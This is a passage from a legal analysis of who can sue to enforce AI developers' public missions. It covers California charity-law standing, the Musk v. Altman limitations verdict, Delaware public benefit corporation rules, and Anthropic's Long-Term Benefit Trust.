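Traynor's majority opinion held that the attorney general had applied the wrong test, because a charity must use its assets for its own purpose, and benefiting the public in some other way is not enough. It also held that the trustees could sue without his permission. Unlike the general public, they were few and responsible for running the college, so letting them sue would not expose charities to harassment. They were also the most likely to find out about a breach. Justice McComb dissented, arguing that the statutes of the time gave the job of enforcement to the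 attorney general alone and that a board acts by majority. California's legislature later sided with Traynor by including directors among those who can sue under section 5142.

The board could still easily end a lawsuit by removing the director who had filed it. Debra Turner was a director of a San Diego charity that her late partner, Conrad Prebys, had founded. His trust would pass its remaining assets to the charity. Prebys's disinherited son threatened to contest the trust, and the board authorized a settlement over Turner's objection. The settlement cost $15 million, of which $9 million went to the son and the rest to taxes. In May 2017 Turner sued the other four directors for breach of charitable trust, self-dealing and lack of care. At the board elections that November, the four nominated one another but not Turner.

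The lower courts dismissed Turner's case because she was no longer a director, but the Supreme Court of California unanimously reversed them in 2023. The court relied partly on the wording of the statutes, which let a director "bring an action" and do not require the director to stay in office until it ends. It added that the opposite rule would let directors accused of wrongdoing end a lawsuit by voting out the plaintiff. The court did not require Turner to prove that the board had retaliated against her, since plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of other directors' motives. It also declined to distinguish directors who lose their seats from those who resign.

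If section 5142 covers the Foundation, any one of its eleven directors could sue the others without winning a vote. Kolter and Christiano are most likely to have grounds for a case about safety, because they sit on the Safety and Security Committee but not on OpenAI Group's board. They may not want to sue, though, since Kolter has reported no pushback against the committee. The directors who serve on both boards could also sue, but they would probably be challenging decisions they helped make. Someone who sat only on OpenAI Group's board would not qualify, because section 5142 requires a director of the charity.

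A safety-minded director who expected to lose her seat would have to sue before the vote. *Turner* lets a director continue a lawsuit she has already started, but gives no right to start one afterwards. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers threw out a self-dealing claim under section 5233 by Musk and Shivon Zilis, both former directors of the charity. She found that neither was a current director, officer or member, and that past membership was not enough (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). They had claimed in their complaint that Musk was a member from OpenAI's founding until February 2018, when he left its board, which suggests that he counted directors as members.

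The American Law Institute's restatement on charitable nonprofits, which Guerrero cited, would let a director begin a lawsuit after losing her seat if she lost it for trying to address the alleged harm. The institute is a body of judges and lawyers, and courts often follow its restatements, which summarize the law. A California judge could adopt the restatement's position, but would have to reconcile it with the wording of section 5142.

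OpenAI's 2023 crisis shows why it matters whether a director sues before or after leaving the board. Toner left the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back as chief executive. If she had first sued in California to stop that settlement, and section 5142 applied, she could have continued the case after leaving. She would have needed to file within days and find lawyers willing to take on a company worth tens of billions of dollars. Any money she recovered would have gone to the charity.

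Losing a seat on OpenAI Group's board would not have the same effect. If investors dismissed a director from that board for being too cautious, she could stay on the Foundation's board and sue as one of its directors.

### Donors with and without conditions

Donors in California have been in a stronger position to sue since the Court of Appeal decided a dispute over a professorship. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (Vogel, 2005), the donor had given $1 million in 2000 for a chair in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). A signed agreement required the holder to be a trained cardiac surgeon with an established research record, and UCLA had to send the donor annual accounts. If UCLA did not meet the terms, the money would go to the University of California's medical school in San Francisco. The donor sued in 2003, alleging that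 UCLA had given the chair to an unqualified person despite objections from both the donor and the attorney general.

UCLA replied that the gift was a charitable trust, which only the attorney general could enforce. The court read the agreement as a conditional contract, which the donor could enforce like any other contract. It added that the donor could have sued even if the gift had created a trust. The second conclusion may matter more, because courts usually prefer to treat charitable gifts as trusts. But the judges did not need it to decide the case, and they ruled only on whether the lawsuit could go ahead.

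The article *A Charitable Catch-22* described the decision as the start of a move towards letting donors enforce their gifts. The American Law Institute's 1959 restatement of trust law said that the creator of a charitable trust cannot sue to enforce it, but its 2012 version says that the creator can. Gonzalez Rogers relied on the newer version when she allowed Musk's claim as a donor to go to trial.

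A donor who gives without conditions is in a much weaker position. Under the 2012 restatement, a gift for an institution's general purposes does not create a charitable trust, so the donor has no special terms to enforce. Most people who gave to OpenAI because they liked its mission are probably in this group. The charity must still use their money for that mission, but the attorney general is responsible for making sure it does.

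A donor who cared about safety could have copied the UCLA agreement. For instance, she could have paid for a team to test dangerous models, required yearly reports on its work, and named a university that would get the money if OpenAI closed the team. She would then have had a contract to enforce when the team disappeared. No such agreement has become public. It would have protected only her own gift, and donations make up a tiny share of the money OpenAI now has. A court could move her money to the university without changing OpenAI's other testing.

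### Suing in the public's name

Anyone who doesn't fit another category in section 5142 can apply to California's attorney general to sue as a relator. The applicant must send a copy of the application to the proposed defendant, who has 15 days to object. A successful applicant signs a $500 undertaking and guarantees to pay all the costs of the case. Relators are still not fully independent plaintiffs, because the attorney general can rewrite the complaint, must approve any later changes, and may take over or dismiss the lawsuit at any stage. They also apparently cannot use section 5223 to have a director removed.

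Musk and Zilis applied for relator status to sue OpenAI on California's behalf. Attorney General Bonta's office refused in a letter of 14 April 2025, which OpenAI filed in federal court the next day with its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that the request did not serve the public interest. She added that, as a general rule, "a relator has no personal stake in the relief sought", and that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025).

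Two months earlier, Musk had led a group that offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. His lawyer answered that the California attorney general's office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its nonprofit structure (Tong, Reuters, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). This answer was weak because OpenAI was then planning to change that structure, so the bid was still a real attempt to acquire the assets in dispute.

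Musk's lawyers asked the California attorney general's office to reconsider its refusal to join his suit against OpenAI and said they might otherwise ask a state court to review the refusal, as MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025) reported. By June the office had declined. Noble wrote that the law provided no basis for reconsideration and that she was replying "as a courtesy", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

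The rule against a personal stake excludes people who would use the state's name for private advantage, but it also excludes many who have a reason to spend millions of dollars on a case. In *Turner*, Guerrero made the related point that few people may volunteer as relators, since they must pay every cost and may not recover their lawyers' fees even if they win.

The coalitions that petitioned the states would be better candidates than Musk to sue as relators. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reports that in April 2025 one coalition asked Bonta himself to sue OpenAI before it could restructure. Its petition, as published by the San Francisco Foundation, relies on the attorney general's own power to investigate and to enforce charitable trusts. There is no public sign that this coalition or Not for Private Gain also applied to sue as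 relators.

If one of them applied now, it could truthfully say that it did not want to own any part of OpenAI. But it would have to pay for the case. Because a relator sues in the public's name, it would probably also have to respect the promise in the memorandum not to object to the recapitalization. Bonta would also want to know what the coalition's lawsuit could add to his own. He seems most likely to approve a claim that he supports but has no staff to pursue, such as one about a director's stake in a supplier.

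Meanwhile, the petitioners have turned to a regulator that does not require standing. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), written by two members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, describes the coalition's letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that oversees stock market listings. Aguilar and Bracy argue that the agency should pause OpenAI's listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully discloses the risks of its governance, including the risk that a court might order OpenAI Group to give the Foundation more shares. The agency can act on such a letter or ignore it, but its job is to protect investors, who may not mind a dangerous test as long as OpenAI tells them about it.

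### The concrete injury that federal courts require

Some claims against OpenAI end up in federal court. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal judges to real disputes, so a plaintiff there must show a specific injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy, even if state law gives the plaintiff a right to sue.

Gonzalez Rogers applied the rule strictly in March 2025. Musk and his company xAI claimed that OpenAI had told investors not to fund its rivals. She ruled that Musk could not make this claim himself, because any harm would have been to xAI. The plaintiffs also objected to two people with ties to Microsoft, a former OpenAI director and a former observer on its board. Both had left those roles months before the plaintiffs raised the issue, so she found no present or threatened injury that an injunction could prevent.

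Both parts of the ruling would make it harder for an outsider to sue over a dangerous test. If the test had ended, he would have to show that another was likely. He would also have to show that it threatened him in particular. A small chance of a catastrophe affecting everyone is hard to present as a personal injury, and federal judges tend to leave such general complaints to elected officials. A Foundation director would have less difficulty, because she would be suing over harm to the charity rather than to herself.

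Article III does not apply to state courts, but this would not help most outsiders much, because a California court would still apply section 5142, which does not list them among those who can sue.

Hugging Face could probably show a concrete injury in either kind of court and ask OpenAI to pay for the damage from the break-in. But it would be suing as a victim and not on behalf of the charity, so a judge could grant everything it asked for without considering whether the Foundation's directors had been faithful to the mission.

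## Musk v. Altman and the time limit on claims

Elon Musk is the only person who has taken a dispute over OpenAI's mission to trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him sue as a donor, but he lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. California's attorney general has much longer to sue than Musk had.

### Musk's donations and claims

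Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The total includes $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. In an earlier order, she put his donations at more than $44 million.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders doubted that donors could pay for building AGI. Altman and Brockman seemed to favour adding a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. That September Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman gave similar assurances, but in November he wrote in his private notes that if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that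 converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019 and moved its employees and "substantially all" of the charity's intellectual property to it.

Musk sued on 5 August 2024. Three of his claims reached the jury, as Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*:

- breach of charitable trust, against Altman, Brockman and the Foundation, for using his gifts to build a closed commercial business
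- unjust enrichment, against the same three and OpenAI Group, for unfairly keeping benefits they had gained at his expense
- aiding and abetting the breach of trust, against Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion

Musk wanted about $150 billion to go to the charity rather than to himself, and he wanted the for-profit structure unwound, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their positions. But he owned xAI, a competitor that would have benefited from a court order dismantling OpenAI's business.

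### The rulings before trial

In March 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to grant Musk a preliminary injunction. The main question was whether he was likely to prove that his gifts to OpenAI had created a trust. He had no contract or gift document setting out terms, and relied on emails, including one from 2015 in which Altman proposed a nonprofit "for the good of the world" and Musk answered "Agree on all". OpenAI replied with evidence that Musk himself had considered making it a for-profit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive" but called his chances "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction before trial.

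She mostly agreed with Musk on the other parts of the test. She thought that if a trust existed, protecting it would serve the public interest and an injunction would not be unfair to OpenAI. She also agreed that using the public's money to turn a charity into a for-profit company causes irreparable harm, but noted that his recent bid for OpenAI undermined his claim of such harm.

This reasoning would be more useful to an attorney general than it was to Musk. He had to show that a few emails had turned his donations into a trust, whereas the state can start from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation.

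In April 2025 the judge split the case into two phases so that the claims about OpenAI's structure could go to trial first. OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. A judge can grant it only if there is no genuine dispute about an important fact, and must read the evidence in the other side's favour.

OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing in federal court because he had not given the money to OpenAI directly. He had paid some of it to YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but may advise the fund on which charities to support. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could still sue because he had used his right to advise and the funds had followed his advice. She added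 that the opposite rule would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had given only to support its general work. Such a gift creates no trust, though under the restatement a gift to a hospital for medical research is specific enough to create one. Musk testified that he gave on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. The judge found a real dispute about whether he had attached those conditions, and sent the trust claim to trial. She rejected the idea that a condition counts only if it adds something to what the charity already does.

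That last point could help other donors who gave to OpenAI because of its mission. But it is one trial judge's view, and it makes general gifts harder to distinguish from restricted ones. A donor would still need evidence that she attached the condition when she gave the money.

In the same order, the judge dismissed two claims against Microsoft but not the claim for aiding and abetting, which required Musk to show that Microsoft actually knew about the alleged breach. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, asked whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge thought Scott's comments and later notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives were enough evidence for a trial.

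### Three weeks in Oakland

The trial began on 27 April 2026. Musk testified first, and his lawyer Steven Molo repeatedly said "You can't steal a charity". Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped paying when they refused, and sued only after OpenAI succeeded and he had started a competitor.

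Musk's lawyers said that Brockman had obtained a stake worth $30 billion. The defence answered that the charity's stake was worth roughly $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. That is good evidence against the claim that the charity lost its money, but it is less relevant to whether OpenAI broke a promise to remain a nonprofit and share its technology.

The jurors heard little about whether OpenAI's models are dangerous. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped the parties from offering evidence on AI safety or arguing about it at length. She also did not let the lawyers respond when jurors sent questions on the subject. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial". Some testimony touched on safety, such as Kolter's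 account of the delays his committee had requested, but the jury had no reason to decide whether the committee was doing its job.

Her decision followed from Musk's claims, which alleged that OpenAI had broken promises about its corporate form and its openness. A company could break both promises and still be safe. Publishing a model's code, as an open-source lab would, can even make the model harder to control. An attorney general who wanted a court to examine safety would need to base the claim on it.

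The jury of nine was advisory. Judges traditionally decide claims about trusts, but a federal judge may ask a jury for its opinion on the facts. Gonzalez Rogers gave the jurors a form with eight questions, starting with the time limit, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026).

The jurors began deliberating on Monday 18 May. Meanwhile, the judge began hearing evidence on what she should order if Musk won. Musk's expert C. Paul Wazzan testified that $134 billion of OpenAI's value could be traced to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he had given. An hour into this testimony, the clerk interrupted to announce a verdict. The jurors had taken less than two hours to decide unanimously that the claims for breach of trust and unjust enrichment were too late. After that finding, they were instructed on the verdict form to skip the remaining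 questions.

Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding from the bench and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

### When Musk should have known

California gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. Each period normally starts when the last event needed for the claim happens, but under the discovery rule it starts later if the plaintiff had no reason to know about the wrong. OpenAI therefore needed to prove only that by a certain date Musk knew enough that he should have found out, even if he did not understand everything.

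Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so the cutoff was 5 August 2021 for the trust claim and 5 August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim. If he should have known of the breach before August 2021, both claims were late. If he should have known of it only in early 2022, the unjust enrichment claim was late but the trust claim was not.

OpenAI had several pieces of evidence from before August 2021:

- In 2017 Musk suspected that he was "being swindled", as he later testified.
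- On 31 August 2018 Altman sent him a draft of the terms for the for-profit arm. Musk did not reply.
- On 11 March 2019, the day OpenAI announced that arm, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it.
- In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

The defendants also argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before he sued. He made his last payment on 14 September 2020, almost eleven months before the earlier cutoff. If the breach was the misuse of his gifts, most or all of it must have happened by that cutoff.

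Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden the extent of the change. In March 2019 Altman told him that investors in the new company knew they "should never expect a profit". No evidence showed that Altman had explained the details of the profit cap or told him that nearly all the charity's intellectual property had moved. Musk said he understood what had happened only when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became known, which he placed in late 2022 or early 2023. If that was right, he had sued in time on both claims.

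The September 2020 comment was probably the most damaging to Musk, because it was close to what he later alleged in court. His best reply was that a donor can know a charity has a commercial arm, and even dislike it, without knowing that the charity has handed over almost everything it built. But a plaintiff with good grounds for suspicion is expected to investigate. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, had paid its rent until 2020 and could easily have afforded an investigation. The jury gave no reasons and named no date, so it is impossible to tell which evidence persuaded it.

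Musk dismissed the result as "a calendar technicality". William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called it a substantive decision and accused Musk of holding his claims back to use against a competitor. Savitt's argument has some merit, although the jury did not have to decide Musk's motives. Investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI between 2019 and 2024, and a donor who objects before they invest does much less damage than one who objects afterwards. But the charity's beneficiaries had no control over when Musk sued. If he had been the only person who could enforce the mission, they too would have lost their case because of his delay.

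### The attorney general's ten years

California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a charitable trust, under section 12596 of the Government Code. The period starts when the claim arises and covers lawsuits against a charity and its directors and officers. The table shows how the two periods apply to OpenAI's two main restructurings, assuming that the claim arose on the date shown and that the donor knew about it at once.

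| Event | Donor's deadline for a trust claim | California attorney general's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces its for-profit arm, 11 March 2019 | 11 March 2022 | 11 March 2029 |
| OpenAI completes the recapitalization, 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2028 | 28 October 2035 |

Bonta or his successor can therefore probably still challenge the 2019 transfer of the charity's intellectual property and staff, which is central to Musk's account. The memorandum may not prevent this, because the state's promise not to object covers only the recapitalization. OpenAI would answer that the recapitalization depended on the 2019 transfer, so a challenge to the transfer is also a challenge to the recapitalization. The state could answer that argument more easily if it sought compensation for the charity and left the present structure alone.

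For the recapitalization itself, the state's promise matters more than the 2035 deadline.

When Bonta's office refused to let Musk sue on the public's behalf as a relator, he lost the chance to argue that the state's ten-year limit applied to him. OpenAI was less than nine years old when he filed his lawsuit, so if that argument had succeeded, the time limit would not have barred claims over anything it had done.

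Other claims have shorter limits:

- A director who sues over self-dealing under section 5233 of the Corporations Code has two years after the charity notifies the attorney general of the transaction, or three years after the transaction if it gives no notice. The attorney general has ten.
- California normally allows four years for breach of a written contract. The state might therefore have less time to sue over a broken term of the memorandum than over a misuse of charitable assets.
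- Delaware courts usually use three years as a guide for claims that directors breached their duties. Jennings could argue that this does not bind the state, but she would be safer suing within it.

A ten-year limitation period gives an attorney general enough time to wait for evidence, but staff leave and messages disappear in the meantime. If the state wanted to stop a dangerous release, it would have to act within days, so the limitation period would not matter.

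### What the verdict left undecided

The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, and nobody has yet ruled on whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unjustly. Savitt was therefore wrong to tell reporters the jury had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts". Musk was equally wrong to say there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

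The jurors also skipped two of OpenAI's defences, laches and unclean hands. Laches bars a plaintiff whose unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant. Unclean hands denies a court's help to a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter, and OpenAI based that defence on Musk's attempts to hire its employees for a rival business.

Whether OpenAI "solicited" Musk's donations also remains an open legal question. Both sides filed briefs on it during the trial, as MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) describes. A California statute treats donations that a charity solicits and accepts as held in trust for the purpose it declared when it asked. If Musk's reading of the statute is right, donors may not need to write their own conditions, because the charity's appeal would supply them. That could help people who gave to OpenAI after reading about its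 mission, although most of them would now face the same time limit that defeated Musk.

The finding that Musk sued too late does not stop California from bringing its own charity case on the same facts, because the state has a different deadline. It could also use evidence that Musk's lawyers spent years obtaining, including Brockman's notes and Microsoft's internal messages.

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No public report of a decision had appeared by early December 2026. The timing of the appeal could depend on the second phase of the case, which includes antitrust claims by Musk's side and OpenAI's counterclaims against him, because a losing party usually can't appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim, unless the judge allows it earlier.

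Musk would have difficulty winning an appeal, because when he knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. The advisory verdict technically has "no standing" in a higher court, according to Shari Diamond, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so the appeal would depend on the findings that Gonzalez Rogers made herself. Musk would do better to argue that she misunderstood the law, for example on how much a donor must know before the three-year limit begins. Even if he won, the appeals court would most likely send the case back to Oakland, where a judge or jury would finally have to decide whether OpenAI had broken a trust.

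## Public benefit corporations and labs without a nonprofit parent

California can use charity law against OpenAI because a charity controls the company. Anthropic has no charity in control, so its public purpose binds it mainly through public benefit corporation law, which leaves enforcement to stockholders. Google and Meta are ordinary companies whose charters contain no public purpose.

### The duty to balance

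Delaware's legislature created the public benefit corporation in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (title 8, sections 361 to 368) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. A board deciding whether to release a model would have to weigh the revenue, the people whom misuse could hurt, and the mission. The statute does not rank these interests. OpenAI Group is unusual because its certificate bars directors from considering stockholders' returns in safety decisions.

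When a stockholder challenges a decision, Section 365(b) treats the directors as having met their duties if they informed themselves, had no personal conflict, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board reads its testers' warnings, discusses them, and releases the model anyway because a competitor is about to release a similar one. A stockholder who challenged the release would have to persuade a judge that no sensible person could have agreed to it. If the board instead held the model back for a year, a stockholder who wanted the revenue would face the same test.

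Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing the interests, even if the stock is worth billions of dollars and a delay would lower its price. Under the same section, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Delaware companies may excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so a stockholder who won a lawsuit over the balancing would usually get a court order about the decision but no damages from the directors.

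A PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The statement covers the board's objectives, the standards it adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board picks the standards, and no outsider has to check the statement. An AI developer could measure its public benefit by counting free users and leave out security incidents. A PBC's certificate of incorporation can require it to report every year, publish its statements, or get outside certification, but the statute doesn't require any of these.

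### Which stockholders can sue

The PBC statute does not mention the attorney general. It also gives outsiders no claim against directors for neglecting the public benefit, even if the neglect harms them. Under a different section of Delaware's corporation law, the attorney general can ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abuse of its powers. Courts reserve revocation for serious and persistent wrongdoing, and a judge would be very unlikely to dissolve a major company because its board had weighed safety badly. Jennings can at least influence OpenAI Group through the Foundation, but she has no similar way to influence Anthropic's directors.

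Section 367 excludes most stockholders too. To sue over the balance, they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Open Casebook, a collection of law-school teaching materials, notes that stockholders of an ordinary Delaware company can sue on its behalf however few shares they own.

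OpenAI Group is private, and its March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion. If all its shares were worth the same, a 2% holding would be worth about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft own far more than that, but very few others come close. Employees could pool their shares, but reaching 2% would take a thousand employees with $17 million each. If OpenAI listed its shares, the threshold would fall to $2 million.

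The lower threshold already applies to Anthropic. Its shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At that price, 17,938 shares were enough to sue, or roughly a millionth of the company. Many pension funds could easily meet that requirement.

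A plaintiff suing on the company's behalf must have owned stock when the board made the disputed decision, so someone who buys shares after hearing about a dangerous release will probably be too late to sue. Plaintiffs must also ask the board to bring the claim itself, or show why the directors could not consider the request fairly. Any money they recover goes to the company.

No Delaware court appears to have decided whether a PBC's directors struck the balance properly, so lawyers have to guess how a judge would apply the statute to the release of an AI model. PBCs are still rare among large companies. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems as listed PBCs, and all three are much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

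A stockholder worried about safety might do better with a claim that doesn't concern the balance. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Supreme Court of Delaware let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after listeria in the company's ice cream killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular way of hearing about it. The court held that directors who make no real effort to monitor such a central risk could be acting in bad faith. Section 367 covers only suits over the balance, so its threshold should not apply to such a claim.

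An OpenAI Group stockholder could make the same argument about the Hugging Face attack, but the directors would point to the Safety and Security Committee, and these claims rarely succeed against a board with a working system for monitoring the risk. The remedy is also a poor fit for AI safety, because the directors would compensate the company for its losses. A near miss that cost OpenAI nothing would be a weak basis for a lawsuit, however dangerous it was.

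Delaware law gives stockholders one practical advantage over the public. If they have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing, they can inspect board minutes and the papers that directors received. A stockholder could use this right to find out whether anyone had warned the board about a test.

### The stock-market listings

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares to the public. OpenAI announced a confidential filing on 8 June. It had not decided on timing and said "it may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). As of early December, OpenAI was not known to have published its filing or set a date for the IPO.

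Anthropic moved faster. It made its registration statement public on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on Nasdaq less than four weeks later. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an IPO.

A stock exchange listing makes the balancing duty easier to enforce, but mostly for investors with little reason to enforce it on behalf of safety. People who buy shares on an exchange usually hope the price will rise. Some may still sue because they care about the mission or think a catastrophe would destroy the value of their shares. Investors can also sue on the grounds that the board has given too much weight to safety.

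In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), EyesOnOpenAI asked the agency to make sure that OpenAI's investors know who controls the company. Aguilar and Bracy stress that the Foundation could sell its entire economic stake and still keep control. When the letter was sent, the SEC had proposed reducing disclosure for higher-valued IPOs, which could include OpenAI's because the company could be worth as much as $1 trillion. The SEC is not known to have responded.

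Full disclosure could help people other than investors. Companies that go public generally have to file their important contracts with the SEC. If OpenAI goes public, those filings might include a contract it has kept private, the one that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right. The attorneys general could then compare the contract's terms with what OpenAI promised them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

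Anthropic relies on a separate trust to keep its board faithful to the mission. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust has five trustees, and its rules are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. It is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected that aim.

The Trust owns one special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, which divide money and votes very unevenly. Anthropic's Class N stock is unrelated to OpenAI's Class N stock.

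| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
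| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The founders' Class F share also elects the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Investors have little influence by comparison. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing warns Class A holders they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote.

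#### What the trustees can do

The trustees' main power is to hire and fire directors. They also advise the board and management, and Anthropic has to notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says it can stop them. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the registration statement says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt one itself.

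Empty seats can weaken the Trust's control. In early October 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats but had filled only three, after Jay Kreps resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust's three directors could therefore have lost a vote to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the two other directors it had not chosen. The trustees could have prevented this by appointing a fourth director.

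The Trust also had a vacancy in late October. Its four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The trustees are distinguished, but none is known mainly for AI safety research, so they may depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

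#### Who can change or enforce the Trust

Stockholders may be able to overrule the trustees. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" for investors. The required majority was to grow over time. In October 2026, loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate, which allows the Trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock only if the Trust agrees. The override was therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

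The IPO changed who holds the votes. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the Trust to take over only when enough of them have left. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on KSL, and investors take longer to replace a board with staggered terms.

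It is even less clear who could take the trustees to court. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the Trust's designers as saying that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a "sufficient percentage" of its stock for long enough. If the trustees became too deferential to Anthropic, the company would have no reason to sue them, and its investors might not want to. Delaware's attorney general protects charitable trusts, but a court might not accept that her authority extends to this Trust. Although it is meant to benefit humanity, it is part of a for-profit company's governance.

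The Trust would also have trouble suing Anthropic's directors over the balancing duty. Its single share is far below 2% of the stock and, with no economic rights, is unlikely to have a market value of $2 million. The OpenAI Foundation easily qualifies to sue because it holds more than a fifth of OpenAI Group's stock. Neither body should normally need to sue directors it can dismiss, but the Trust cannot dismiss those the founders elected.

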